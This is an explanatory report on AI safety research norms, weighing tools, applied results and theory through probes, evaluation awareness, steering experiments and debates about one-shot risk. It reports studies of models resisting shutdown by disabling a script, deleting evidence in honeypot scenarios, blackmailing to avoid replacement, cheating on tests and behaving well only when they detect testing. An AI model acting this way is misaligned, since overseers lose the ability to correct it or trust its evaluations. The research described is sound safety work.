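# Norms for publishing practical tools and applied results in AI safety research

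## What counts as a tool, an applied result and theory in AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that developers did not intend. Researchers in the field work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. Some write software, some run experiments on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), and some prove theorems. They disagree about which of these activities deserves the most effort. They also disagree about publication norms, the shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what researchers should publish, where, when and in what detail.

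In this report, a tool is software, a trained component, a dataset or a test suite that other researchers can run for their own safety work. An applied result is a finding, positive or negative, about whether a method works on a stated practical task. Theoretical work is research whose main product is a proof, a formal framework or a conceptual argument.

### A tool: software for running evaluations

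The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, open-source software for evaluating language models, is a tool in this sense. The institute, a government body, released it in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of the most advanced models, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of an AI model or system.

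An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is a table of prompts, each with a target answer or guidance for grading. The solver sends each prompt to the model, and may also prompt it to reason step by step or criticise its first answer. The scorer compares the final answer with the target, by matching text or having another model grade it. The institute's introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket, Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry". A researcher with access to another company's model can run the same items on it by changing the model name in a single command.

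A benchmark is a kind of evaluation that uses a standardised test, usually with a numerical score, to compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A team that spends a week in open-ended conversation with a new model, looking for dangerous behaviour, is also evaluating it, but without a benchmark. The tasks in a benchmark stay fixed because, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) explains, constant test conditions let researchers attribute any difference in responses to the systems themselves. However, once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A score also holds only for the kind of item that the test contains.

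### An applied result: spotting requests for help with cyberattacks

The example here comes from interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Developers specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) therefore describes interpretability as an effort to understand what models learn and why they act as they do, beyond watching their outputs.

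In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an interpretability method could detect requests for help with cyberattacks among users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because people who defend computer systems make very similar requests. A second language model could read every prompt, but this might double the cost of the service. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that learns to detect one property from a model's internal activity, which Gemini computes anyway to answer the prompt.

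To know whether a probe is any good, one needs a baseline: the simplest existing method for the task, against which researchers compare a new one. (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has a looser usage, in which any reference point for a comparison is a baseline.) Kramár and colleagues compared their designs with several earlier kinds of probe and with language models that they had prompted to do the classifying. The simplest of the earlier designs, the linear probe, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score and takes the average:

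score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the model's internal activity at token j, w is a set of learned weights and n is the length of the prompt. The weakness is that a harmful passage filling a thousandth of a long document contributes only a thousandth of the average.

Probes that the team had trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which is an applied result. One of the team's new designs replaces the average with a maximum, so that the most suspicious token counts in full however long the text is. The best probes roughly matched the language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the system passed only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model, the error rate fell below that of either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Attackers who adapted their wording to the defence still succeeded about as often as before. Google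 has since deployed probes of this kind.

### Theoretical work: predicting a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, works mostly on theory. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, its researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied the mathematical problem of using a simple neural network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

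The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, is to run many inputs through the network and average the results. For a mean squared error of about ε², this takes about 1/ε² inputs. Each input takes about n² operations in a network with n units per layer, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues run no inputs. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how its cumulants change from layer to layer. Cumulants are summary statistics. The first are the means, the second are the covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε², which is less than sampling needs by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough error target and activation functions (the non-linear step in each layer) that are polynomials.

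The new method is relevant to safety because of rare events. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million samples will almost certainly contain no instance of it. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. So far the results cover untrained networks with random weights, and it is unclear how far they carry over to a working language model.

### Why the division is one of degree

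The same paper shows how the categories can overlap. Its main product is a pair of theorems, so it counts as theoretical work. But the team also published the code and tested the method against the sampling baseline on networks with 256 units per layer. In some cases, the method was more than 100 times better.

A theorem can also yield a measurement. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, describes learning in models where many different parameter settings do the same job. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) makes it possible to estimate the theory's central quantity for a particular trained network. V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is within ε of the trained network's own. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and λ is the coefficient.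 A large λ means that few neighbouring settings work as well, so the solution is more complex. Barez and colleagues report that the coefficient can distinguish models that were trained under different conditions but ended with similar losses.

Tools also depend on theory. Sparse autoencoders, one of the most common tools in interpretability, are based on decades of earlier theory about sparse coding. They rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people may be able to name.

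Some researchers instead divide the field into basic and applied research, which puts the line in a different place. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay on the research forum LessWrong, counts as basic any work that seeks knowledge before solutions, including experimental work on subjects such as scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance. The essay borrows the idea of "use-inspired basic research" from the political scientist Donald Stokes. The classic case is Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, which met his goals of both understanding a biological process and solving a public health problem.

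### From concepts to experiments

For most of its history, AI safety had little to experiment on. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history, describes a long period of speculation, followed in the 2000s by more rigorous reasoning with tools from decision theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky around 2000, was central to this work. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contributed its best-known thought experiment, about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

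AI safety researchers began turning to experiments around the time OpenAI was founded in 2015. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined the company in 2021, credits much of the shift to Paul Christiano, who argued that very capable AI might come from existing methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. If so, researchers could start working on safety with the systems they had. The shift sped up in 2020 with GPT-3, an early large language model. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI professor, GPT-3 could do a great deal, but getting it to do so took specialised skill, and methods for getting models to do what people wanted suddenly had commercial value. Some theorists disagree that the field had been waiting for such systems. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, published on the website If Anyone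 Builds It, they recall arguing in 2015 that there was already plenty of research to do.

Publication became contentious because the new experiments concerned commercial products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the work of applying it to language models, and *What just happened?* links this work to ChatGPT and the investment that followed. Christiano, who took part, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. *Diary of a Doomer* reports that it became hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. Experiments on the most advanced models also require access to them, which gives the companies that own the models a say over what is published.

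### How results reach other researchers

Only some of the field's outlets use peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and advise on whether to accept it. Preprint servers are public archives that don't require peer review, and arXiv is the main one in machine learning. Workshops are small meetings, usually attached to a conference, that take shorter or unfinished papers. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The waiting times below are typical and run from when the work is finished to when its first readers see it.

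| Channel | Who checks the work first | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint server | Moderators, for relevance and form | One to a few days |
| Machine-learning conference | Unpaid fellow researchers | Three months or more |
| Workshop | Organisers and volunteer reviewers, more lightly | Several weeks |
| Journal | An editor and referees, often in several rounds | Several months to over a year |
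| Research forum | Site moderators at most; readers comment afterwards | Hours |
| Company blog | The company's own staff | At the company's discretion |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Appears with the model |
| Code repository | Nobody; users report faults afterwards | None |

arXiv normally releases a paper the same day if it arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday, unless moderators hold it, according to the help page *Availability of submissions*. Another help page, *Why is my submission on Hold?*, invites authors to write in if a hold lasts more than 48 hours. First-time authors may also need an endorsement from an established author.

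Conferences are too slow to compete with online publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that three months at the frontier of AI are "like three years in the rest of the world". By the time a conference opens, most people in the field have already seen its important papers online. Journals have declined more, and even senior machine-learning researchers have largely left them for preprint servers.

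LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the rationalist community, is even faster, and Transformer credits it with detailed exchanges that formal venues rarely host. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. New members must first earn the trust of existing ones, and working in the field is not enough to qualify.

Deciding how far to trust work that has not been peer reviewed takes judgement. Barez and colleagues print their citations in two colours, one for peer-reviewed papers and books and the other for preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. They ask readers to be cautious with the second group but do not assume it is worse, since some of it comes from leading organisations and may have been thoroughly reviewed internally.

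### Three positions

Researchers who want to build and test would put most effort into tools and into applied results on concrete tasks with current models, and would share both quickly. Researchers who put theory first think that safety methods for much more capable AI will need a basic understanding that nobody has yet, and that the field should put more of its effort into developing it. Researchers who would publish less think that many safety findings also help make AI more powerful or easier to misuse, so some should be shared only with a small circle or kept private.

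## The case for building tools and testing them on concrete tasks

Researchers who favour building and testing tools think that safety work should start from a practical task and that methods should be judged by their results on it. The fullest statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team posted in December 2025. Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand neural networks through their weights and internal activity. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks, which means recovering the algorithms they have learned. It gave this up as its main goal because progress had been disappointing and because newer models had begun to show signs of deception and other behaviour that safety researchers had mostly had to imagine until then.

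### Ajeya Cotra on experiments and theory

Others had argued for experiments well before this. In a 2022 forum discussion, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said that most of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover was empirical, measured both by the hours it would take and by the credit it would eventually deserve. She was sceptical of most theoretical research she had seen, with the main exception of work by the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, she pointed out, was her husband. But she also thought there was less good experimental work than there could be, partly because many people doing experiments focused on what she saw as side issues.

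In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra still described much of AI safety research as very similar to ordinary machine-learning research. She expected AI systems to help most with this work, since developers can train them best on tasks that give quick feedback, such as whether a program runs. But if AI proved very good at mathematical research, she thought funders should perhaps move towards "more mathy" projects, because they could get much more of that work done. On this view, the right balance between experiment and theory depends partly on which of them AI can speed up, and it may change within a few years.

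### Feedback from proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's argument starts from the claim that researchers easily fool themselves. They can spend months improving a metric without knowing whether it matters. The authors think they did this in 2024 with sparse autoencoders. They reduced the reconstruction error, the gap between a model's real internal activity and the autoencoder's version of it, but they could not say how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would let anyone do.

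Their remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models. Researchers choose it because success should indicate progress on a goal that they cannot test yet, called a North Star. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, a suitable proxy task would be to find a present model that does this and suppress the behaviour. Researchers should judge a proxy by whether success on it would make them more confident of having moved towards the North Star.

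Proxy tasks include more than benchmarks. In one that the team admires, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The task can also be a single prediction, for instance that a small change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour and stated without interpretability terms. For example, it considers a sparse autoencoder feature that seems to represent the idea of being tested weaker evidence than a finding that a direction built from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

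Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the day after the post, in which he pointed out that a finding can be true and still useless. An objective test catches false findings, but avoiding useless ones requires a well-chosen North Star.

The team also claims that research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. Most research directions lead nowhere, so it helps to find out early. They would make the same claim even if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps. Their evidence is their own experience over many projects. The claim is plausible, but the post contains no controlled comparison between teams that use proxy tasks and teams that don't.

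### Simple methods first

Once researchers have a task, Google DeepMind advises them to try the simplest methods before anything elaborate, an approach it calls "method minimalism". These methods include changing the prompt, training a probe and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Their example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was working through a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal, even when prompted to allow the shutdown. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation, but when the team read the chain of thought, they found that Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems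 and comply with the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

The explanation may not hold for every model. Palisade, a research group that studies such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team could not investigate because those models are closed to outsiders. The team guesses that models trained specially for coding may treat the script as another puzzle to solve.

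Simplicity also has practical benefits. Each extra component of a method adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and engineers are unlikely to run a complicated technique on a large model in production. The rule allows new methods once someone has tried the standard ones and found out why they fall short. For example, Kramár and colleagues built new probes for Gemini after the usual averaging had worked poorly on long prompts.

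### How a project runs

One of the two kinds of project Google DeepMind describes is the focused project, which starts with an account of how the work could help AGI go well, derives a guiding goal (a "North Star") from it, and then looks for a proxy task. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang ran one under the DeepMind team's supervision. They wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they identified the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept and removed them. The method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

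An exploratory project starts from curiosity, and the proxy task comes at the end. Researchers pick a setting likely to produce something interesting, such as real cases of deception by a deployed model. They set a time limit, typically two weeks for this team, and review what they have learned every few days. When the time is up, they look for a task that would show whether their insight is real. If they cannot find one, they should normally drop the project or try another approach to the same problem. Any extension must have its own time limit, and there should be only one.

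Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin explored what a model learns from training to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at correcting itself too. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test the idea, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

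### What the argument assumes

The authors' two premises are that the researcher's main priority is for AGI to go well and that the work should pay off within about ten years. They think either premise is enough to support some of the approach. People who only want to understand neural networks have less use for a North Star, though they should still test their insights on something objective. People who are sure AGI is a long way off have less reason to hurry.

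The team states another assumption only in its replies to objections. It expects that, if dangerous AI arrives soon, the first such systems will be fairly similar to current language models. If they turn out very different, success on today's proxy tasks may mean little. The team replies that nearly all experimental safety work would then lose value, which is true but doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold.

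The team's conclusion is about the next researcher to enter the field. They do not want reverse-engineering to stop, and they say it is hard to tell how many people are doing it. They also accept that strict time limits might prevent some breakthroughs, which are hard to plan by starting from a practical use. Team members disagree on how much open-ended work to do. Still, the team expects researchers left to themselves to do too much of it, because many find it the most appealing.

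### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (harmful actions its developers did not intend) before releasing it in 2025. According to the team, the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%.

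Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in real use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves better when it notices a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it suspected a test. When an automated auditor kept reversing its political opinions to see whether the model would flatter it, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model called out the test, or refused because it suspected one, in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of its own cases, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1.

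The 0% and the 8% come from a set of 100 artificial "honeypot" scenarios, which offer the model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. An upcoming compliance check could expose this misconduct, and for a short time the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record.

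To suppress evaluation awareness, Anthropic used activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its internal activity or subtracting something from it. The simplest version needs two sentences. The researchers gave the model "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded its internal activity at the last token of each, and took the difference:

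v = a(fictional) − a(real)

The vector v is a direction in the model's internal activity that roughly stands for "this is fiction". While the model worked on a honeypot, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v at every token:

xⱼ′ = xⱼ − c·v

Here xⱼ is the activity at token j, and c sets the strength. The output doesn't visibly change if c is too small, and it becomes nonsense if c is too large. The team made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took another ten from the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the scenario with the students, the normal model refused to delete anything. With one of the vectors suppressed, the model finished its routine work and then deleted the files.

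### How well the figures hold up

Anthropic's own results are more mixed than the summary of 0% and 8% suggests. The company ran the same kind of experiment on two other tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
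| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% figure is thus close to the highest rate that any vector produced on one test. Most vectors produced rates between 0% and 5%. Even the highest rate was below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

The effect looks real. As a control, Anthropic steered the model with ten random features of the same strength. This reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so not every strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. Anthropic could not completely rule out that the vectors also represented something about ethics, in which case suppressing them would have weakened the model's scruples directly. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the prompts mentioned good or bad behaviour.

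Evaluation awareness explains at most part of the model's good behaviour. If it were the whole explanation, suppressing it should have brought back something like the old rates on all three tests, and it did not. Google DeepMind therefore overstates the case when it writes that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, and that it has also improved in other ways. There is also little sign that the model was trying to cheat. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's less sinister explanation, that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

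The example also gives only moderate support for simple methods. Google DeepMind reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, despite the field's work on sparse autoencoders. But in Anthropic's longer automated audits, two vectors stood out for raising several kinds of worrying behaviour: one from the pair of sentences about fiction and reality, and a sparse autoencoder feature for "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic had also scaled the two kinds of vector differently, so the experiment was not a fair comparison. Still, a vector made from two sentences did about as well as a tool that takes far more resources to build, which is a good reason to try the simple method first.

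The research did not follow Google DeepMind's procedure for a focused project, as the post acknowledges. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, began by wondering what would happen if you steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not especially along the way, and is wary of focusing too much on them. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting things are easy to find, and that most researchers need time limits more. The example is better evidence for working on real models than for choosing the proxy task in advance.

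### What researchers would publish

Google DeepMind thinks a paper that proposes a method should compare it with baselines on a task that matters for safety, and one that offers an explanation should test a prediction that could have failed. It puts less weight on novelty, since researchers may not yet have properly tried the standard methods on a new problem, and finding out which ones work is a contribution in itself. It also wants more people to build datasets and infrastructure for others, once it is clear what is holding the work back.

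Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 4.5 shows how a shared tool can help. Much of the testing used an automated auditor, in which one AI model plays out scenarios with another and a third model grades the result. Anthropic prepared an open-source version and gave an early copy to the UK AI Security Institute, which used it to build some of its own tests of Sonnet 4.5 at fairly short notice. The institute found that the model commented on being in an evaluation in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic could publish this result next to its own figures as a check, though only a partly independent one because the two organisations shared some software.

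According to Google DeepMind, outside researchers can work this way too, because simple techniques need less computing power. But they cannot reproduce everything, because steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which normally only the developer can provide for a closed model such as Sonnet 4.5.

### When the proxy replaces the goal

The best-known objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Google DeepMind accepts that the law applies here, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains an open admission, such as a note that it should now lie. Researchers could raise this detector's score on a benchmark full of such admissions, even to a perfect score, while it still missed every case of careful deception.

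Even the team's preferred proxies have weaknesses of this kind. In the hidden-goal experiment, the investigators had access to the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Some investigators could succeed with little more than a clever text search. It is unclear whether this would work on a model that had picked up a bad goal without anyone planting it.

The authors reply that researchers must regularly look for flaws in their own proxies. They should ask how someone could do well on the task without advancing the real goal, what they would miss by relying on this measure alone, and what would happen on different data. If a proxy no longer tracks the real goal, they should change it or find another. When no good proxy exists yet, the authors would usually wait. For example, they think it is important to detect deception in future models that reason in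 strings of numbers instead of words, but they know too little about what such models will look like to study the problem productively now.

The choice of which number to improve also matters. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers could reasonably search for vectors that suppressed evaluation awareness, but searching for those that produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the experiment was supposed to measure the rate of misbehaviour.

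Anthropic's alignment tests were themselves proxies for behaviour in real use, and Sonnet 4.5 shows how such a proxy can become less reliable. Anthropic suspects that the model became more aware of being tested because its safety training had come to cover situations broadly similar to some of the tests. The company responded mainly by calling for more realistic scenarios. Google DeepMind notes that this is difficult, partly because models can recognise text that another language model wrote, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce a test.

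Soon afterwards Anthropic stopped relying on one of its proxies, at least temporarily. Earlier system cards had included results from scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic left the full results out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and explained why in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The model had often said that it was being tested, and the scenarios were so similar that it had probably recognised many others as tests without saying so. Anthropic no longer trusted the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

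That is what the authors' reply to Goodhart's law requires, but it depended on the model mentioning that it suspected a test. A model that recognised the tests without mentioning them would have given much less warning. This may have happened in the students scenario, where the normal model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but behaved differently when its awareness was suppressed. Checks on internal activity may therefore become necessary for maintaining a proxy. Anthropic repeated its suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than its predecessors and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

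## The case for putting theory and basic understanding first

Researchers who put theory first agree that experiments on current models are informative but doubt that they are enough, for three reasons. First, methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, at a point where nobody gets a second chance. Second, people who make the most important discoveries can rarely explain in advance what those discoveries will be useful for. Third, nobody can make a strong claim that an AI system is safe without a science for predicting how it will behave.

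### Only one chance

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to launching a space probe. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. An earlier lander, Viking 1, could receive software updates by radio, which gave NASA a way to recover from mistakes. But in 1982, an update to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact with it.

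Researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but what they learn must carry over to systems that could. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between the two is much larger than the difference between space and the vacuum chambers where engineers test spacecraft, partly because a capable AI can work out whether it is being tested. An AI that behaves well when it has little to gain from misbehaving may also act differently when it has much more to gain.

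Yudkowsky's comparison of NASA with medieval alchemists supports putting theory first. The Mars Observer nearly succeeded because NASA understood the physics. The alchemists had plenty of recipes and observations but did not know why any of them worked, and they never came close to turning lead into gold. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are more like the alchemists. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, not that researchers should work everything out on paper. He says it is impossible in principle to prove an AI safe with mathematics, and denies that MIRI ever hoped to do so.

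*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) applies similar reasoning to choosing which research to do. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, expects AGI to look very different from current models. Gao argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on a new kind of model, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if researchers understand why it works. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs.

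Hubinger (2025) shares the worry, although he considers most current models fairly well aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a memo to colleagues at Anthropic, he writes that the field has so far met only the easy version of the problem, because misbehaving models usually wrote out their bad reasoning in the chain of thought and researchers could bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios.

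Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward a model for gaining money and influence, and enough training on them could produce a model that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own. Such a model would have a reason to behave well during training so that training did not change its goals, and its developers would then see nothing to correct. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He wants a science of generalisation that would predict from a model's training how it will behave in situations that nobody can check.

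The UK AI Security Institute has also looked at how long present methods will last. Its report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

### How much carries over from weaker models

This argument favours theory only if AI could cause a disaster from which people cannot recover. Experience with weaker systems must also be too poor a guide to prevent that disaster, and theory must be a better one.

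Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, separates the first two conditions. He takes the critical moment to be the first time AI could overpower humanity if it tried. He thinks people might prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing many AIs from reaching it together would be harder. But even if the moment comes, people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had practised under less dangerous but similar enough conditions. The claim that AI developers cannot do the same needs a separate argument.

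The best evidence against that claim comes from *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took seriously the theoretical warning that more reinforcement learning could make models deceptive. Early results seemed to support it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In 2025 he wrote a worried memo to colleagues, which he now says did not age well. In automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

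Anthropic used simple remedies to stop its models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. It made extra training examples, prompts for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the system that scores the model's answers. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour in Anthropic's tests was close to zero.

A rate near zero can partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests, as Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 showed. Leike responds by pointing to the next model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made it much more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. This is good evidence that simple methods kept working as models improved during 2025, but it covers only models whose work people could check, which Leike calls "easy mode". Models have advanced a great deal since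 he wrote in January 2026, so people may not be able to check their work for much longer.

Leike's plan for what comes afterwards is for researchers to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, make sure they can trust it, and let it solve the rest, instead of aligning superintelligence directly themselves. A reader's comment under his post raises a serious problem. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and miss them. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people must also work on the hard problems themselves, partly because they may need to solve some before they can trust the AI researcher.

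Sam Marks, one of the colleagues Hubinger consulted, writes in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparation with weaker AI can substantially reduce it. How much it helps depends on the time available, how well people use that time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. The crux is how much preparation helps, so Marks seems right to call the disagreement with Yudkowsky quantitative. Stories about space probes show that preparation can fall short, and a good year of audits shows that it can help, but neither establishes how much is enough.

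There is less evidence on whether theory would carry over better to much more capable models. Gao gives a good reason to expect that it would, but no example of a theory that correctly predicted how a safety method would behave in such a model.

### Discoveries that nobody could have justified in advance

Google DeepMind asks researchers to explain how their work will help AGI go well. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and now studies how agents form coalitions, argues in a comment under its post that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory, while considering only plans that might work within ten years.

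Most of the comment is about other parts of AI safety, which Ngo considers less principled than Google DeepMind's approach. He thinks much of the field has stopped trying to solve alignment and mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. In later replies, he distinguishes this work from engineering, which tries to make models better aligned, and from science, which he wants more of. He counts work as science if researchers know in advance that its success would reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He fears that pragmatic interpretability will begin as engineering and gradually turn into persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could end up mainly producing evidence that models are dangerous.

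Ngo says only two parts of AI safety seem reliably good to him: mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, and he does not think humanity's survival depends on researchers understanding intelligence from first principles. But he thinks engineering needs some luck to reduce the risk and can easily do harm.

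Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo calls engineering, which includes much of what most people would call science. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even if nobody can be sure of this beforehand. Both could be right about history, since Shah is describing how most progress happens and Ngo is describing a few of the largest steps. They disagree about which kind of progress AI safety needs.

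Ngo's argument also depends on curious researchers making major discoveries often enough, and soon enough, to matter. The examples of Newton and Darwin cannot show this, because Ngo chose them for their success. We would also need to know how many people followed their curiosity and found nothing.

Some recent examples are smaller in scale. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of a different type of model. The discovery of register tokens, a kind of scratch space in image models, improved those models too. In both cases, better understanding led to more capable AI, which is not necessarily safer AI.

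The best empirical reply to Ngo is Google DeepMind's experience in 2024, when its team could not tell whether its work on sparse autoencoders was making progress. The team says the difficulty is knowing which ideas are worth years of persistence.

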